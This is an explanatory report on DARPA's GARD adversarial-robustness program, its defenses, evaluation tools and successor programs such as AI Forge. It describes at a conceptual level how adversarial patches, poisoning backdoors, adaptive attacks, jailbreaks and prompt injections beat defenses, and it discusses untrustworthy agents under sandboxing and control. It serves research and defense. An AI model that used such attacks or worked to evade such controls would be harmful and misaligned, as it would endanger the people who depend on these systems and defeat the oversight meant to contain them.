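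Levine and Feizi's method already comes close to that limit. It can divide the training set into *N*/*n* groups, each just large enough to train a good model, so an attacker has to corrupt about half of the groups to win the vote. If the conjecture is true, better voting schemes can improve the result only by a constant factor, and larger gains require models that need fewer examples.

Levine and Feizi's variant for a weaker attacker, who can change labels but not images, fits this account. Each model could learn from all the images without their labels, and needed labels only for the images in its own group. On CIFAR-10, they trained 1,000 models with about 50 labels each. Accuracy was 89.0%, and for half the test images the prediction was guaranteed to hold against up to 392 wrong labels, compared with 175 for the best earlier method.

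GARD's more abstract theory dealt with simpler models or particular trade-offs. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020), which Sulam and Arora's award supported, concerns models that describe an input as a combination of a few learned patterns and then classify that description. The researchers hoped their results would carry over to more complex models. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) is about how making a model resistant to attackers can reduce its resistance to natural changes in the data. This kind of work explains parts of the problem but is far from the theory of every possible attack that Draper wanted.

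### Attacks the defender did not train against

DARPA wanted defenses that work against broad classes of attack, which ordinary adversarial training does not provide. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) demonstrated the problem on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth category of ImageNet. A model trained against small changes to each pixel kept 55.7% accuracy under that kind of attack. Its accuracy fell to 3.7% under attacks that limited the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, and to 4.6% under attacks that slightly shifted parts of the image.

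They proposed training against every change that people would not notice. No formula for human perception exists, so they estimated how similar two images look by passing both through a neural network and comparing its activity at each layer. Images that look alike to people tend to produce similar activity, even when their pixel values differ a good deal.

To check the substitute, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original and an altered image for a second each and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Across types of attack, the network's measure of distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who saw a difference.

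The attack changes an image to increase the model's error, with a penalty whenever the distance from the original exceeds the limit. Perceptual adversarial training is adversarial training with a faster version of this attack.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the model against five kinds of attack not used in its training. They counted an image as a success only if the model labeled it correctly under all five. The new method scored 32.5% on ImageNet-100. The best model trained on a single kind of attack scored 12.3%, and the one trained against small pixel changes scored 0.5%.

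This broader protection lowered the model's accuracy on unaltered images to 72.6%, compared with 89.1% for an undefended model. Against small pixel changes alone, the broadly protected model scored 45.0%, about 11 points below the model trained specifically for them.

The method was also far from solving the problem Laidlaw and colleagues had set themselves. It did better than its rivals against several known attacks, but they reported that their own strongest attack, which made barely visible changes of the kind used in training, cut the model's accuracy to 2.4%. An attacker free to choose any inconspicuous change could still fool the model almost every time.

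Laidlaw and colleagues left out patches because people can see them. *Segment and Complete* defends only against patches, so a user who expected both kinds of attack would need both defenses. Liu and colleagues found that *Segment and Complete*, their defense, became less effective as patches became fainter.

The project also produced two new attacks, although DARPA had told GARD teams not to develop any. The project had other funders, and its training method needed an attack to train against. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), which acknowledges support under the GARD solicitation, is also about creating attacks. DARPA seems to have applied the ban loosely, which was sensible.

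### The results on DARPA's scale

These papers report accuracy or precision rather than the two scores DARPA devised for GARD, but they include the figures needed to calculate rough equivalents. The table treats standard adversarial training as the baseline and uses the adaptive-attack results for *Segment and Complete*.

| Defense and test | No attack or defense | Attack, no defense | Attack, baseline | Attack, new defense | DFOM | DIBD |
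|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Segment and Complete*, COCO, 100-by-100 patch | 49.0 | 14.4 | 18.6 | 44.0 | 0.86 | 7.0 |
| *Segment and Complete*, xView, 100-by-100 patch | 27.2 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 22.1 | 0.77 | 8.8 |
| Perceptual training, ImageNet-100, all five attacks | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 32.5 | 0.36 | 65 |
| Perceptual training, ImageNet-100, its creators' strongest attack | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.03 | Undefined |

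*Segment and Complete* appeared in December 2021, during GARD's second phase. Its reported results would have met both of that phase's targets for images, a DFOM above 0.7 and a DIBD above 2, but not the final DFOM target of 0.95. Perceptual training would have met the first phase's targets on the five-attack test but fallen well short of the second phase's DFOM target.

The DIBD column confirms that the measure is of little use when the baseline is weak. Perceptual training scores 65 even though it is right only about a third of the time. Its DIBD would be 2.6 if the baseline were the model that scored 12.3%. In the last row, DIBD is undefined because the baseline recovers nothing, which makes the divisor zero.

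Small pixel changes are the most studied kind of attack, so results on them can be compared with work outside GARD. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the best defense against these changes was TRADES, an existing version of adversarial training. It was 52.5% accurate under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. An undefended network was 94.8% accurate without an attack and 0% accurate under attack, so the DFOM of TRADES was about 0.55. A DFOM of 0.95 would have required 90% accuracy under attack. These figures date from 2020, and adversarial training has improved since.

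All these conversions are rough. DARPA's evaluators were to choose their own scenarios, attacks and baselines, but here the researchers tested their own defenses. Precision in finding objects also differs from accuracy in labeling a whole image. *Deep Partition Aggregation* does not fit the scale, because DFOM depends on accuracy under a particular attack and the method gives a minimum accuracy for every attack up to a certain size.

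DARPA's officials were more confident. Matt Turek, deputy director of the agency office that ran GARD, said in March 2024 that the program had "built state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and noise patterns, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. He said Google researchers had helped create some of the algorithms. He gave no scores, and the research papers do not include the results of DARPA's own evaluations, so an outsider cannot tell from either whether any team reached 0.95.

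Turek's claim fairly describes where the best papers stood when they came out. *Segment and Complete* outperformed the defenses that Liu and colleagues compared it with, and perceptual training more than doubled the next-best score on its main ImageNet-100 test. But "state of the art" only compares a defense with other defenses, and in this field the leading defense can still be easy for attackers to beat. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that this was true of *Segment and Complete*, and the 2.4% in Laidlaw and colleagues' own paper shows that it was true of perceptual training.

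*Deep Partition Aggregation* seems the most lasting of the three results. Later work has extended it without overturning it, and researchers understand the reasons for its limits fairly well. It is also the least ready for use, since few people would give up about 25 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 for protection against nine poisoned images.

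## GARD's evaluation tools

In December 2021 DARPA released the tools for running GARD's evaluations, though the teams' papers do not report the scores from those evaluations. Two Six Technologies, a defense contractor, supplied Armory, a testbed for running attacks against defended models. IBM supplied the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defenses that it had started before GARD. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, supplied APRICOT, a collection of photographs of adversarial patches. Google Research supplied a set of deliberately weak defenses for people to practice on. Bruce Draper hoped to copy cryptography, where researchers publish their methods so that others can try to break them.

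### How ART and Armory fit together

IBM began ART in 2018 and gave it to the Linux Foundation in 2020. An IBM manager told VentureBeat that DARPA paid IBM to maintain and extend ART during GARD. ART covers evasion and poisoning attacks, as well as two kinds that GARD left out. Extraction attacks copy a model by sending it queries, and inference attacks reveal private facts about the training data.

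According to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), ART provides a standard interface to models built with different machine-learning software. Most attacks need little from a model beyond its predictions and gradients. Once a user wraps a model in this interface, they can run any suitable attack in the library against it and combine several defenses on it.

Armory assembles the parts that ART provides into a complete test. Each test begins with a scenario, which describes a system, its likely attacker and the measures of success. *Scenarios*, part of Armory's documentation, lists about ten, covering photographs, satellite images, speech, video and simulated driving. In one of the simplest, a classifier sorts overhead images by what they show, and a human operator glances at its output or ignores it.

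The data set for this scenario, RESISC-45, has 45 kinds of scene and 700 images of each. The first 500 images of each kind are for training, the next 100 for checking the model during development and the last 100 for testing. Two Six provided a trained neural network so that research teams could focus on defenses, but a team could use a different model if its defense needed one.

The attack in this scenario comes from ART and is a universal perturbation, a single faint pattern that the attacker adds to every image. Ordinary evasion attacks compute a new pattern for each image. A universal perturbation is closer to a physical attack because the attacker can prepare it without knowing exactly what the camera will see. The pattern must not be obvious at a quick glance. In a second version of the test, the attacker uses a patch covering up to a quarter of the image.

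The defense in Two Six's own example is JPEG compression. It saves each image at medium quality before classification, which discards some of the fine detail that small alterations depend on.

A user lists all these choices in a configuration file and starts the test with one command. Armory measures the model's accuracy on unaltered and attacked images and writes the results to a folder. Its other measures include accuracy for each kind of scene and the computing resources that the attack and defense use. Armory can also save some of the attacked images so a person can check how visible the changes are.

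Without a defense, the model was 93% accurate on unaltered images and 6% accurate under the universal perturbation. JPEG compression raised accuracy under the perturbation to 40% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 92%. It did not help against the patch, where accuracy fell from 23% to 21%.

### Repeatable results can still be wrong

Armory runs each test in a container, a package that holds a program and specific versions of the other software it needs. Two laboratories testing the same defense can otherwise get different results because they use different versions of a library or guess differently at a setting the original paper left out. If they use the same container and configuration file, they should get nearly the same result. A user can also replace only the defense, which makes comparisons fairer.

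A repeatable test can still give the same misleading result every time. JPEG compression, which dates from the early 1990s, recovered 34 of the 87 points of accuracy lost to the perturbation. Its DFOM was therefore 0.39, above GARD's first-phase target of 0.3. It scored this high because Two Six created the attack using the undefended model and then tried the same images on the defended one, so the attack did not take the compression into account.

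An attacker who did know could get past it with the method Athalye and colleagues used on similar defenses. The 40% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the defense's robustness. Two Six acknowledged this, and the scenario called for adaptive attacks on the research teams' defenses. Someone still has to design those attacks, though. Armory's developers made attacks and defenses interchangeable, but Tramèr and colleagues found that an adaptive attack is useful because it is tailored to one defense.

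Two Six's figures also suggest a problem with DIBD, the GARD measure that divides the accuracy a new defense recovers by the accuracy a baseline recovers. DARPA had suggested adversarial training as a baseline, but most of the baselines in Armory's documentation are forms of compression. Against the patch in the overhead-image test, JPEG compression did worse than no defense, so a defense that restored all the lost accuracy would have a DIBD of −35. In a video test where one attack cut accuracy from 92% to zero, video compression restored it to 81%, so a perfect defense would score only 1.14, far below the phase 2 target of 10. If DARPA scored the teams against these baselines, the DIBD results probably meant very little.

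The scenarios with several sensors, which DARPA planned for GARD's later phases, are more informative. They show that a second sensor does not necessarily make a system harder to fool. In a test that combined satellite radar with optical images, a patch covering 5% of just one of the two images cut accuracy from 58.3% to zero, and JPEG compression did not help at all.

A simulated driving test was more encouraging. When the detector used only an ordinary camera, a small patch cut its precision score from 0.43 to 0.19, mostly by making it report objects that weren't there. When the detector also had a depth sensor, which the attacker could not alter, the score fell only from 0.51 to 0.48. The test used 10 images, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

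### Photographing adversarial patches

Most early patch research took place on a computer or in a controlled setting. *APRICOT* (Adversarial Patches Rearranged In Context), by Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), examined what happens when ordinary people photograph printed patches in ordinary places.

Researchers designed patches that make a detector report an object that isn't there. A patch on a road might make a self-driving car stop for a car that doesn't exist. To make a patch, they pasted a pattern into random photographs at different sizes, positions and angles. They measured how strongly the detector reported the intended object, adjusted the pattern to strengthen the response, and repeated this 500 times. Averaging over many views allows a patch to work from places the attacker did not plan for.

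The team made 60 patches, one for each combination of ten kinds of object (including apples, people and suitcases), two shapes and three detectors. They printed them 10 inches across on matte card. In the summer of 2019, several months before GARD's research teams were due to start, 20 volunteers photographed the patches with their phones in public places. The collection has 1,011 photographs, and the patch usually fills about 2% of the image.

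The table shows how often a patch fooled the detector it was made for, first when the team inserted it digitally into other photographs and then when the volunteers photographed it.

| Detector | Any false object, digital | Any false object, photographed | Intended object, digital | Intended object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 89% | 43% | 50% | 17% |
| SSD | 70% | 20% | 23% | 6% |
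| RetinaNet | 78% | 29% | 39% | 3% |

Much of the fall in the last two columns seems to come from patch size rather than from printing and photographing, because the digital patches were much larger, at 5% to 25% of the image. Among patches covering less than a tenth of the image, those made for Faster R-CNN produced the intended object 7% of the time when inserted digitally and 15% of the time when photographed. For the other two detectors, both rates were 5% or less. However, the chance of any false object fell sharply even among small patches, for example from 80% to 41% for Faster R-CNN.

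Some of those false objects may have had little to do with the adversarial pattern. Detectors often reported square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts, and the collection has no matching photographs of ordinary bright cards for comparison. The rate at which detectors reported the intended object is the better measure of what an attacker can control, and it was low. Patches made for one detector also transferred poorly to others. Those made for Faster R-CNN produced the intended object in 5% of photographs on RetinaNet and in none on SSD.

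Braunegg and colleagues then tested how easily software could find the patches. They trained a detector on photographs with artificial patches added, and it found 98% of the real ones with few false alarms. Its precision score was 0.943 out of 1, and a detector trained on squares and circles of random noise scored almost the same, 0.936. Both had apparently learned to find brightly colored, heavily textured shapes, so a more natural-looking patch might get past them. Later attacks on the *Segment and Complete* defense confirmed this.

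Liu and colleagues, who built *Segment and Complete*, used APRICOT for their small test on real printed patches. They also had three people outline the patches more precisely than the original boxes did, and published the outlines.

APRICOT's main weakness is that the patches are fixed. Nobody can redesign a patch in a photograph from 2019 to beat a defense from 2021, so a test on APRICOT is always a transfer attack against a new defense. Armory later added Dynamic APRICOT, which has photographs of blank green boards in 15 scenes, from various distances, heights and angles. The evaluators insert a new patch digitally and match it to the lighting. (DARPA's 2021 announcement praised APRICOT for letting users project patches in 3D, which describes this later version better than the original.)

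In Armory's tests on Dynamic APRICOT, the stronger of two attacks made the detector report the intended object 99% of the time, with or without JPEG compression. The printed patches succeeded at most 17% of the time. Part of this gap must come from no longer printing and photographing the patches, so the new version allows adaptive attacks but is somewhat less realistic.

### Practicing on broken defenses

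Google Research's self-study repository helps people learn how to attack a defense, which ART and Armory cannot do. It contains what DARPA called "test dummies", which are defenses based on common ideas and known to be broken. A researcher picks one, tries to evaluate it properly and finds out where it fails.

The exercise works because the dummy defenses are known to be weak, so a high score can only mean that the evaluation went wrong. When researchers cannot break a new defense, the defense may be strong or their attack may be weak, and they have no easy way to tell which. Draper said the aim was to help GARD's own teams understand how their ideas really work and avoid common mistakes.

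This was arguably the best conceived of the four products. Tramèr and colleagues had shown that defenders were already running adaptive attacks, but badly, so better software alone would not have fixed the problem. However, researchers can use a dummy to learn only about mistakes that somebody has already noticed, and practice does not remove their incentive to stop attacking once the results look good.

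### Armory moves to another Pentagon program

In 2023, Two Six Labs began adapting Armory for a new customer, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a Pentagon program that develops software for testing AI systems. In *Armory open-source strategy*, a memo to JATIC's leaders, the company explained that it had started with an exact copy of GARD's Armory and changed it radically. It proposed to publish the new version as armory-library and let it replace the old one.

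The original repository now opens with a notice that only organizations in GARD should use it and that everyone else should switch to armory-library, according to the *armory-testbed* entry on Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software. The original code still has a permissive license, so the notice seems to be more advice on which version to choose than a real restriction. The code was last changed in January 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms.

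The original version of Armory ran whole tests in containers from a configuration file. With armory-library, users write their own program and use the parts of Armory they need. This is easier to fit into existing work, but users have to keep track of their own software versions. The library partly compensates by recording the settings and results of each test.

The new version also lacks the original's scenario for poisoned traffic-sign data, which measured whether a defense discarded unusual but clean images along with the poisoned ones. According to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, the new version concentrates on evasion, and its developers planned to add poisoning later. It requires ART version 1.15.1, although ART has since had several major updates. Fixing the version keeps results comparable, but newer attacks are missing unless users add them.

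On the armory-library page, Two Six Technologies acknowledges its DARPA contract and an Army contract for JATIC. NIST's Dioptra, a testbed for attacks on machine-learning models, is a separate project that Two Six does not mention in its account of armory-library's origins.

### ART and HEART

IBM's researchers still lead ART's development, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, and the Linux Foundation still hosts it. As of June 2026, the latest release was version 1.20.1, which came out on July 7, 2025, according to pepy.tech's download statistics page, *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*.

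Recent versions of ART have mostly extended its image tools. Version 1.18.0 added an attack that overloads object detectors, and 1.19.0 added two more evasion attacks and a method of detecting adversarial examples. Version 1.20.0 added support for newer versions of YOLO, a popular family of object detectors, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. In that version, IBM also dropped support for two old machine-learning frameworks and removed any attacks that worked only with them. Repeating an older experiment may therefore require an older version of ART.

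None of these three releases added jailbreaks or prompt injections. ART has worked with models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, since version 1.16.0, but its evasion attacks mostly make small numerical changes to an input, which don't suit text. Testing a chatbot also requires someone to judge whether its answers are harmful.

Companies have built separate tools for testing language models. IBM's AI Robustness Evaluation System (ARES) automates attacks on AI applications. According to IBM Research's *ARES documentation*, a user specifies a target, a goal, an attack strategy and a way of judging the result. Intel, which led one of GARD's teams, released a toolkit called LLMart, which Cornelius, Arvinte and colleagues describe in *LLMart*. Cory Cornelius had also helped create the method that Braunegg and colleagues adapted to make APRICOT's patches. Some of the expertise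 in attacking image models therefore carried over to language models, even though ART itself changed little.

ART has also had a serious security flaw. One of its optional components loads model files in a format that can contain program code, so an attacker who supplies a malicious file can run code on the tester's system. Averlon's *CVE-2026-31229* rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10 and lists every version up to 1.20.1, still the latest release in June 2026, as affected. The flaw matters most to people who test models from untrusted sources, who have good reason to want a tool like ART.

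IBM built the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART) with the Pentagon's JATIC program for defense uses such as drones and surveillance, according to *DATAWorks*, a short account of the project. HEART contains a selection of ART's methods. It follows JATIC's common standard for test software, so engineers can use it with the program's other tools. It also includes guides for newcomers and an application that requires little programming.

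IBM added a black-box patch attack and a standard score for object detectors in version 0.4.0, according to Safety's *heart-library*, a copy of the release notes. Both are useful for testing a drone's camera. But a model that withstands a few ready-made attacks may still be vulnerable to others, as in Armory's JPEG example.

JATIC also seems to have funded ART directly. In announcing version 1.16.0, ART developer beat-buesser listed several changes with labels that combine the names JATIC and IBM.

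### How many people use them

ART is far more popular than either version of Armory. The table combines figures from pepy.tech, Ecosyste.ms and OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, a page that tracks software linked to research papers. A star is a bookmark on GitHub, where the developers keep their code.

| Tool | Recent development | Stars | Downloads in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
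| Original Armory | Last change in January 2024 | 183 (August 2025) | 227 (about September 2025) |
| armory-library | 73 changes in the year to about September 2025 | 18 (about September 2025) | 61 (about September 2025) |
| ART | Last change in December 2025 | 6,028 (June 2026) | 27,716 (June 2026) |

ART's downloads may have fallen slightly. ClickHouse's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* showed about 33,000 downloads a month in May 2025, although the number of stars has grown since then. DARPA can claim only part of the credit for ART's popularity, because IBM started the library before GARD and outsiders also contributed to it.

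Armory originated in GARD, and few people outside the program seem to have adopted it. By about September 2025, the original version had 45 releases and 2,030 recorded changes from 27 contributor accounts, but Two Six's staff made most of the changes. No other published package depended on it. This limited adoption isn't necessarily a failure, because Armory's main purpose was to test GARD's defenses, which required only a few dozen users.

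All these counts are rough. The download counts include automated downloads, since many software projects download every library again each time they run their tests. Installing armory-library also downloads ART, which adds to ART's total. The 2,985 changes recorded for armory-library include much of the history it inherited from the original, and the same 458 changes by David Slater of Two Six appear in both records.

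Public download statistics also miss some use of the tools. They do not count downloads from JATIC's closed server, which holds a copy of armory-library, and a military laboratory could test hundreds of models with a single copy. They also leave out researchers who used APRICOT's photographs, as Liu and colleagues did, and anyone who learned from Google's broken defenses how to attack their own work properly.

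## How GARD ended and what the Pentagon funded next

GARD ended on schedule. Its planned 48 months, starting on December 1, 2019, would finish at the end of November 2023. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon's budget documents included plans to pass GARD's products to other parts of the Defense Department in fiscal 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024). DARPA requested nothing for fiscal 2025 because the work was wrapping up. DARPA could have stopped the program after any phase, but a budget request as late as 2024 suggests that it let the program run to the end.

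The end of GARD is therefore weak evidence of what DARPA thought of the results. A university group could continue the same work with DARPA money only if the agency started a similar program.

### What GARD cost

DARPA paid for GARD from Defense Research Sciences, a budget line for basic research in computing, electronics and materials. According to DARPA's *Defense Research Sciences* (2019), the budget book for that line, GARD grew out of technical problems in Lifelong Learning Machines, an earlier program on models that keep learning after their initial training. GARD appears as RAIAD, apparently an earlier name, in one sentence of the entry.

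| Fiscal year | Amount for GARD | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $6.1 million | Budget for the year then under way |
| 2020 | $17.2 million | Request |
| 2024 | $10 million | Request |
| 2025 | None | Request |

In 2019 DARPA planned only to identify the causes of vulnerability and develop measures of robustness. For 2020 it requested nearly three times as much money so that teams could develop defenses and begin building the testbed.

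This was an ordinary sum for a DARPA program on AI. For 2020 the agency also requested $16.8 million for Machine Common Sense, which started at about the same time as GARD, and $14.5 million for Learning with Less Labels, on training models with less labeled data. It requested more for two older programs. DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (2019), the budget book for a line of applied research, lists $26.1 million for Explainable AI and $25.6 million for Assured Autonomy, which looked for guarantees that machines would stay safe while they learned.

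The amounts for 2019, 2020 and 2024 add up to $33.3 million. If GARD cost between $10 million and $25 million in each year from 2021 to 2023, the total was between $63 million and $108 million. The $25 million limit is about what Assured Autonomy was due to receive in 2020. Split equally among GARD's 15 or so partners over four years, the total would be roughly $1 million to $1.8 million a year each. The real shares must have varied a lot, and requests can differ from what an agency spends.

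The $10 million for fiscal 2024 is more than the original schedule required. Only two of GARD's 48 months fell in that year, and at the 2020 rate of spending they would have cost less than $3 million. The rest presumably paid for the handover and for teams that finished late.

DARPA also requested less money for basic research in 2024. HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences*, a commercial summary of federal budget data, gives $404 million for the whole budget line in 2023 and a request of $312 million for 2024, a cut of 23%. DARPA expected the line to recover to $463 million by 2028, and it sometimes moves programs between budget lines, so the cut may be partly bookkeeping. The cut cannot explain why GARD ended, since DARPA had fixed the program's length in 2019, but it may have made 2024 a bad year to propose a similar program.

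### What the Pentagon took over

On March 27, 2024, DARPA's Matt Turek said that "some of those tools and capabilities" from GARD had gone to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which could adapt them to military needs. The Pentagon had set up CDAO in 2022 to speed up its use of AI. Turek was speaking at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, according to its transcript, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024). DefenseScoop made a broader claim in its headline, that DARPA had transferred technology to shield military AI systems.

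Turek did not say which tools he meant, and he named no military system that used a GARD defense. The handover may have resembled an earlier one, in which Media Forensics, a DARPA program on detecting manipulated images and video, gave its algorithms to CDAO's predecessor. That office assessed the algorithms and demonstrated them across the armed forces, which is far short of building them into equipment.

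The documented part of the GARD handover is two pieces of testing software, armory-library and HEART, both made for JATIC, a CDAO program. Two Six began adapting Armory in 2023, so the transfer was under way well before Turek spoke about it. The Pentagon can use these tools to attack its own models and measure the damage. No comparable public record shows the Pentagon adopting the defenses that GARD's university teams invented.

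This is roughly what one would expect from the research. CDAO would have had to retrain a defense such as *Segment and Complete* on military images and test it against attacks again before relying on it. A testbed is much easier to hand over because it is useful even when every defense tested on it fails.

Turek also described a second route, in which a company that sells or maintains a product for civilian customers can keep it working for the military too. This avoids the usual trouble of finding a Pentagon budget for upkeep. IBM's toolbox roughly followed this route. Armory had few users outside the government, so its future depended much more on CDAO.

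### No direct replacement

DARPA still had money for AI when GARD ended. It had invested more than $2 billion since 2018 through its AI Next campaign, of which GARD would account for 3% to 5% by the estimate above. The 2025 budget request that contained nothing for GARD included an additional $310 million for AI Forward, DARPA's initiative on trustworthy AI, according to DefenseScoop. Trustworthiness covers much more than attacks, so a robustness group could not count on getting any of that money.

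How DARPA chooses programs explains part of the gap. Turek told his CSIS audience that ideas come from the program managers and that "everyone is on a clock". Siegelmann had left and Draper was due to return to his university, so another program on the subject would have needed a new manager who wanted to run it.

Turek also said that a DARPA program can build up or rebalance a research community in a field the military needs, or quickly give soldiers a new capability. GARD was close to the first kind. After four years of funding defenses, an official could reasonably think that DARPA had done what it could for that community and should find out how well real military systems withstood attacks.

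Language models had also made planning harder. Turek said he had never in his career been so uncertain about the right technical approach. He did not know how far existing methods would go and doubted that they were guaranteed to lead to human-level intelligence. He did not connect this uncertainty with GARD, but it would be a good reason to hesitate before committing to four years of work with fixed numerical targets.

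### Testing in the field

About a year after the handover, DARPA introduced a program that pays red teams, groups that act as an enemy, to test AI on battlefield systems. Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian managed the program from the DARPA office that had run GARD. He presented it to prospective bidders on March 12, 2025, in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025).

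SABER takes up a question that GARD left open, which is whether attacks that work in the laboratory also work on the battlefield. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025), researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in the laboratory, where they control the data and can see inside the model. An enemy usually can do neither, since it may not know which model a drone carries and cannot choose the weather or the camera angle. APRICOT had already shown that physical conditions can matter a lot, since the printed patches in its photographs worked far less often than digital ones.

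Field tests could therefore show that some well-known attacks are less dangerous than the research suggests. They could also reveal weaknesses that laboratory work misses, because a military system includes radios, ordinary software and human operators as well as a model, and an attacker can combine attacks on several of them.

SABER's approach fits the evidence on broken defenses better than GARD's scoring system did, because a red team's job is to design attacks for a specific target. The disadvantage is that university researchers will probably learn much less from SABER's results than they did from GARD's published papers, since the military has an obvious reason to keep secret a list of ways to defeat American equipment. The agenda for SABER's meeting with bidders listed an "open session" and a security review, which implies that part of the meeting was closed.

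SABER also cannot support a typical university robustness group as GARD did, though some university researchers may take part. GARD paid doctoral students to invent defenses and publish them. SABER's red team needs people who can work on military systems, often under security rules that are awkward for an American university with many foreign students.

### Proofs about what a model concludes

DARPA's interest in theory under GARD reappears in Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA), a program for which it invited proposals in early 2026. CLARA aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions by following explicit logical rules. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) reports that DARPA objects to the usual practice of attaching a reasoning program to a finished language model, because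 the result has few real safeguards. DARPA wants researchers to build the two together from components such as neural networks and logic programs, so that people can check the system's conclusions by following a proof.

CLARA is only a partial successor to GARD. A proof can establish that a car will always brake for anything it has identified as a stop sign, but not that the car's vision model will identify the sign after someone has put stickers on it. Logical rules might catch some deceptions, for instance by rejecting a speed-limit sign where the map shows a junction. If they miss one, the system will reach a false conclusion even if its reasoning is correct.

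### AI Forge and the return of the universities

AI Forge is the program closest to GARD in its dependence on universities. DARPA set it up with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a report on the problems the agency wants researchers to solve, the program covers interpretability (understanding why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping a model to what people intend), and adversarial robustness.

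The idea came from the White House rather than a program manager. In America's AI Action Plan, issued in July 2025, the White House told DARPA to lead a program on these three subjects with CAISI and NSF. Adversarial robustness returned to DARPA's open research because the plan specifically included it. In January 2026 the organizers held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies to agree on the problems.

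The attacks have changed since GARD. DARPA now describes attackers who exploit generative models, manipulate how agents use tools, and adapt over many steps against a live system. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs or sending messages.) Jailbreaks and prompt injections fit this description. None of the report's five robustness problems involves cameras or stickers.

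One of the five is poisoned training data, which GARD had also studied. Companies train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents, on text from much of the internet, and DARPA considers it probably impossible to guarantee that all of it is clean. DARPA also says that the same small number of altered files can be enough to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the training set. If 200 files were enough, they would make up 2% of a training set of 10,000 files but only 0.00002% of a set of a billion. A larger training set would therefore make the altered files harder to find without making the attack harder.

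DARPA therefore wants training methods that provably limit the influence of suspect data. Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation*, from GARD, does this by taking a vote among separately trained models. Doing the same for a chatbot would mean training dozens of foundation models, each on a fraction of the data. That would be extremely expensive and would probably make each model worse. AI Forge's researchers would need a cheaper method with the same kind of guarantee.

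Another problem is an attacker that is itself an AI system. DARPA warns that such a system could make thousands of attempts a second. If one attempted jailbreak in 1,000 succeeds, a person who tries once a minute will need about 17 hours on average, while a program that tries 1,000 times a second will need about one second. A defense that detects the probing and blocks the account after 50 attempts would limit either attacker's chance of success to about 5%, at least until they open another account.

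GARD had excluded methods that only detect an attack. AI Forge calls for defenses that detect an attack and respond to it, and it counts a defense as successful if it makes attacks harder without making the system useless. Computer security is usually judged this way, and the standard seems more realistic for language models than DARPA's earlier target of recovering 95% of lost accuracy.

DARPA is far more ambitious about groups of agents. An attacker who takes over one agent may use it to feed false information to the others. DARPA wants rules of cooperation that still work when some agents are untrustworthy, and ways to find and isolate those agents. Its stated goal is systems that are "architecturally incapable of being manipulated by a thinking adversary" into catastrophic failure. Nothing in the record of image defenses suggests that researchers are close to such a guarantee.

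The fourth problem goes back to GARD's origins. It concerns models that keep learning from new data while in use, the subject of DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines program. An enemy who can influence the data can gradually corrupt such a model. Hostile changes are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones because a model in a war zone will constantly receive unfamiliar data. DARPA holds that the benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks, and it wants ways to remove the effect of bad data without retraining the whole model.

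The last of the five is measurement. DARPA wants common measures of performance under adaptive attack and repeatable tests that officials can use when deciding whether to approve a system. GARD had much the same aim, and the objection from Tramèr and colleagues, that each defense needs its own attack, still applies. But if DARPA is right that AI systems can adapt their attacks very quickly, evaluators could use these systems too, and designing a new attack for each defense might no longer take an expert weeks.

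Some of AI Forge's work on control would also help against outside attackers. DARPA assumes that an agent may be untrustworthy, so it asks for sandboxes, closed environments that limit what the agent can do and what information it can pass on. A prompt injection does less damage when the agent has no permission to send secret files anywhere. DARPA suggests requiring approval only for the riskiest actions, because checking every action in advance would slow the agent down.

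### Who decides, and who can take part

Unlike GARD, AI Forge will distribute money through a forum of companies, universities and government agencies. A nonprofit will run the forum, which will "identify, fund and manage" research led by universities, according to NSF's *AI Forge*. The projects are meant to be fast, and DARPA plans to revise its list of problems every six months, whereas GARD's teams knew in 2019 roughly what DARPA would test them on in 2023. Frequent revision makes sense when models change quickly, but it is hard on doctoral students, who need a problem that lasts several years.

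In return, universities would gain access to the companies' models and computing power. A GARD team could train an image classifier on its own equipment, but no university can train a leading language model, and a researcher who can only send queries to one is limited to black-box methods.

The arrangement also gives the companies a say in research on the weaknesses of their own products. AI Forge will need separate evaluators, like GARD's, for its results to be convincing.

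*DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, a summary by the consultancy EverGlade, says that DARPA invited only American universities to describe what they could offer, and that each could submit one response by June 22, 2026. Foreign universities had been able to apply to GARD. AI Forge's participants would share the rights to their results, preferably as open-source software, so the results should be about as available to readers as GARD's were, though fewer people can join the program.

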